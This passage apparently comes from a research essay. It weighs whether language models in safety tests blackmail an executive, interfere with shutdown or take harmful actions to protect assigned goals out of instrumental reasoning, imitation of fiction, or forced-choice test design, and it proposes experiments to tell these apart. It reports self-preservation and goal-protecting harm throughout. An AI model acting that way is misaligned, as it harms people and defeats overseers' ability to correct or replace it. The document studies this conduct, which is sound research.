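All these experiments leave doubt about why the models acted as they did. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. Three of the reviewers rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the full range of that property, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. None of the studies scored well on whether its results would apply to real use.

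Uuk and colleagues say the evidence on strategic deception doesn't settle whether models are pursuing goals or matching patterns under artificial prompts. The same doubt applies to the blackmail test. A model might blackmail the executive because it has worked out that his plan would defeat its goal, because AIs in fiction do such things, or because the test gave it few other options.

The first of these explanations gains support from Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They studied one openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B, with 14 goals and 18 harms, from minor disruptions to a hundred deaths. They first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms was more severe, and used its answers to place goals and harms on separate scales. Then they combined every goal with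 every harm, and had the model choose between doing the harm and losing the goal. They predicted how strongly it leaned towards harm with the formula

lean towards harm = *a* + *b* × importance of the goal − *c* × severity of the harm

where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the model's choices. The formula accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in choices that they hadn't used to fit it. Using only the goals accounted for 23 per cent, and using only the harms for 30 per cent.

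This resembles how an agent would decide whether to eliminate something, by weighing the loss against an objection to harm. But the model could also be imitating people, who weigh harms against goals in much the same way. The experiment also did not vary the chance that an attack would fail, which should matter a great deal to an instrumental reasoner.

An agent might also have learned to get round obstacles without reasoning about them at the time. Researchers at Palisade Research suggest, according to Chin, that training on mathematics and programming may reward models for correct answers even when the models get them by ignoring instructions. This would resemble what happened in Gathering, where rewarding agents for apples taught them to fire at rivals.

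According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic thinks the blackmail was mainly imitation of internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in preserving itself. Training on stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail, which fits this view but doesn't prove it. The stories could have taught the model to value people's interests more highly, which would also restrain a model that had used blackmail as a means to its goal. The energy experiment is better evidence of imitation, because its agents had no assigned goal that surviving would help them achieve.

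Imitation and instrumental reasoning can also work together. A fictional computer that blackmails its owner usually has a plan, and a model that imitates it may have to make one too. The source of the plan would matter little to the executive but a great deal for predicting what the model would do next, because an imitator's behaviour should change with the story, while a planner's should change with its chances of success.

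The third explanation is that the test itself may produce the behaviour, since some prompts leave a model only two options or give it conflicting instructions. Critics of shutdown studies have blamed conflicting instructions for some models' interference with shutdown, although Chin reports that clearer instructions reduced the interference without ending it in most models. In the upgrade study, telling Qwen3-30B to accept replacement cut its rate of self-serving reversals from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent, and from 33.2 to 3.2 per cent when the model used reasoning. Uncertainty about what the user wanted may therefore explain much of the original behaviour.

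Jaipersaud and Creager measured how much the form of a test can change the result, using scenarios they wrote for 94 of their conflicts. The model chose harm in 47.8 per cent of responses when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 73.8 per cent when it had to select one of five software tools instead. The goals and harms were the same in both versions.

They then put the same conflicts into a simulated mailbox, where the model could act over several turns. When the prompt stated that the harmful action was the only way to protect the goal, the model took it in 45.3 per cent of runs. When the model could see the relevant messages but had to work out what would protect the goal, the rate was 25.4 per cent. When it also had to find the messages, the rate was 2.8 per cent. A test that spells out the harmful option can therefore lead to harmful actions far more often than one that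 leaves the model to discover it.

But the last figure is low partly because the model rarely made a clear choice. In 84 per cent of those runs, it neither did the harm nor clearly refused to. In the remaining runs, it chose harm about one time in six. Qwen2.5-32B is a small model by 2026 standards. A more capable agent would presumably find the messages more often, and might then do harm more often too. The exact figures are also uncertain, because one of the paper's authors checked 30 runs by hand and agreed with the automatic classification in only 25.

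Forcing a model to choose between two options explains why a test produces more harm than ordinary use would, but not why one model attacks and another shares. A model with only two options can still refuse the harmful one. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, for example, refused to kill their neighbours.

### Experiments that could tell them apart

Researchers could test the three explanations by changing one feature of the blackmail scenario at a time. The table gives what each explanation would predict for the rate of blackmail if it were the whole story:

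| Change to the scenario | Instrumental reasoning | Imitation of stories | Forced or unclear choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replacement will pursue the same goal equally well | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| The same conflict appears in a setting unlike familiar fiction | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| The prompt clearly allows the model to accept the shutdown | Little change | Little change | Falls |

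Suppose a model blackmailed the executive in 40 per cent of runs when its successor had a different goal. If it also did so in 38 per cent of runs when the successor had the same goal, protecting the goal could explain very little of its behaviour. If it did so in only 5 per cent of the same-goal runs, protecting the goal would probably explain most of it.

It is difficult to change one factor without changing others. When Migliarini and colleagues called the successor a fine-tuned version of the model, they may have changed both what the model regarded as itself and what it expected the successor to do. Hao and Ho trained models to identify with different things, and those that identified with something that can exist in several copies, such as weights or goals, preferred to make copies of themselves. Researchers could try to separate the two effects by giving each of these models a task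 and seeing whether it protected what it identified with or what the task required.

Researchers could also look inside the model. If it blackmails people because it expects to lose its goal, an internal representation of that loss should become active before the blackmail, and suppressing that representation should reduce the blackmail. The earlier experiments on fear and desperation used this method, but a representation of desperation can reflect a character's feelings as easily as a plan. A representation that tracked the chance of completing the task would be better to test.

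Realism is a harder problem because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviour in realistic conditions without acting irresponsibly. Nobody should give a model the means to kill a real person to see whether it would, but the obstacle doesn't have to be a person. A laboratory could run a language-model agent that computes digits of pi on the same isolated machines as a weather-forecasting program, and give the agent permission to end processes. The researchers could then vary how likely the weather program is to take the processors, how useful its storm warnings are, and how often attempts to delete it fail. An agent reasoning instrumentally should leave the weather program running while its warnings are worth more than the processors, and delete it soon after they stop being useful. An agent acting out a story about a ruthless computer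 would have much less reason to change its behaviour at that point.
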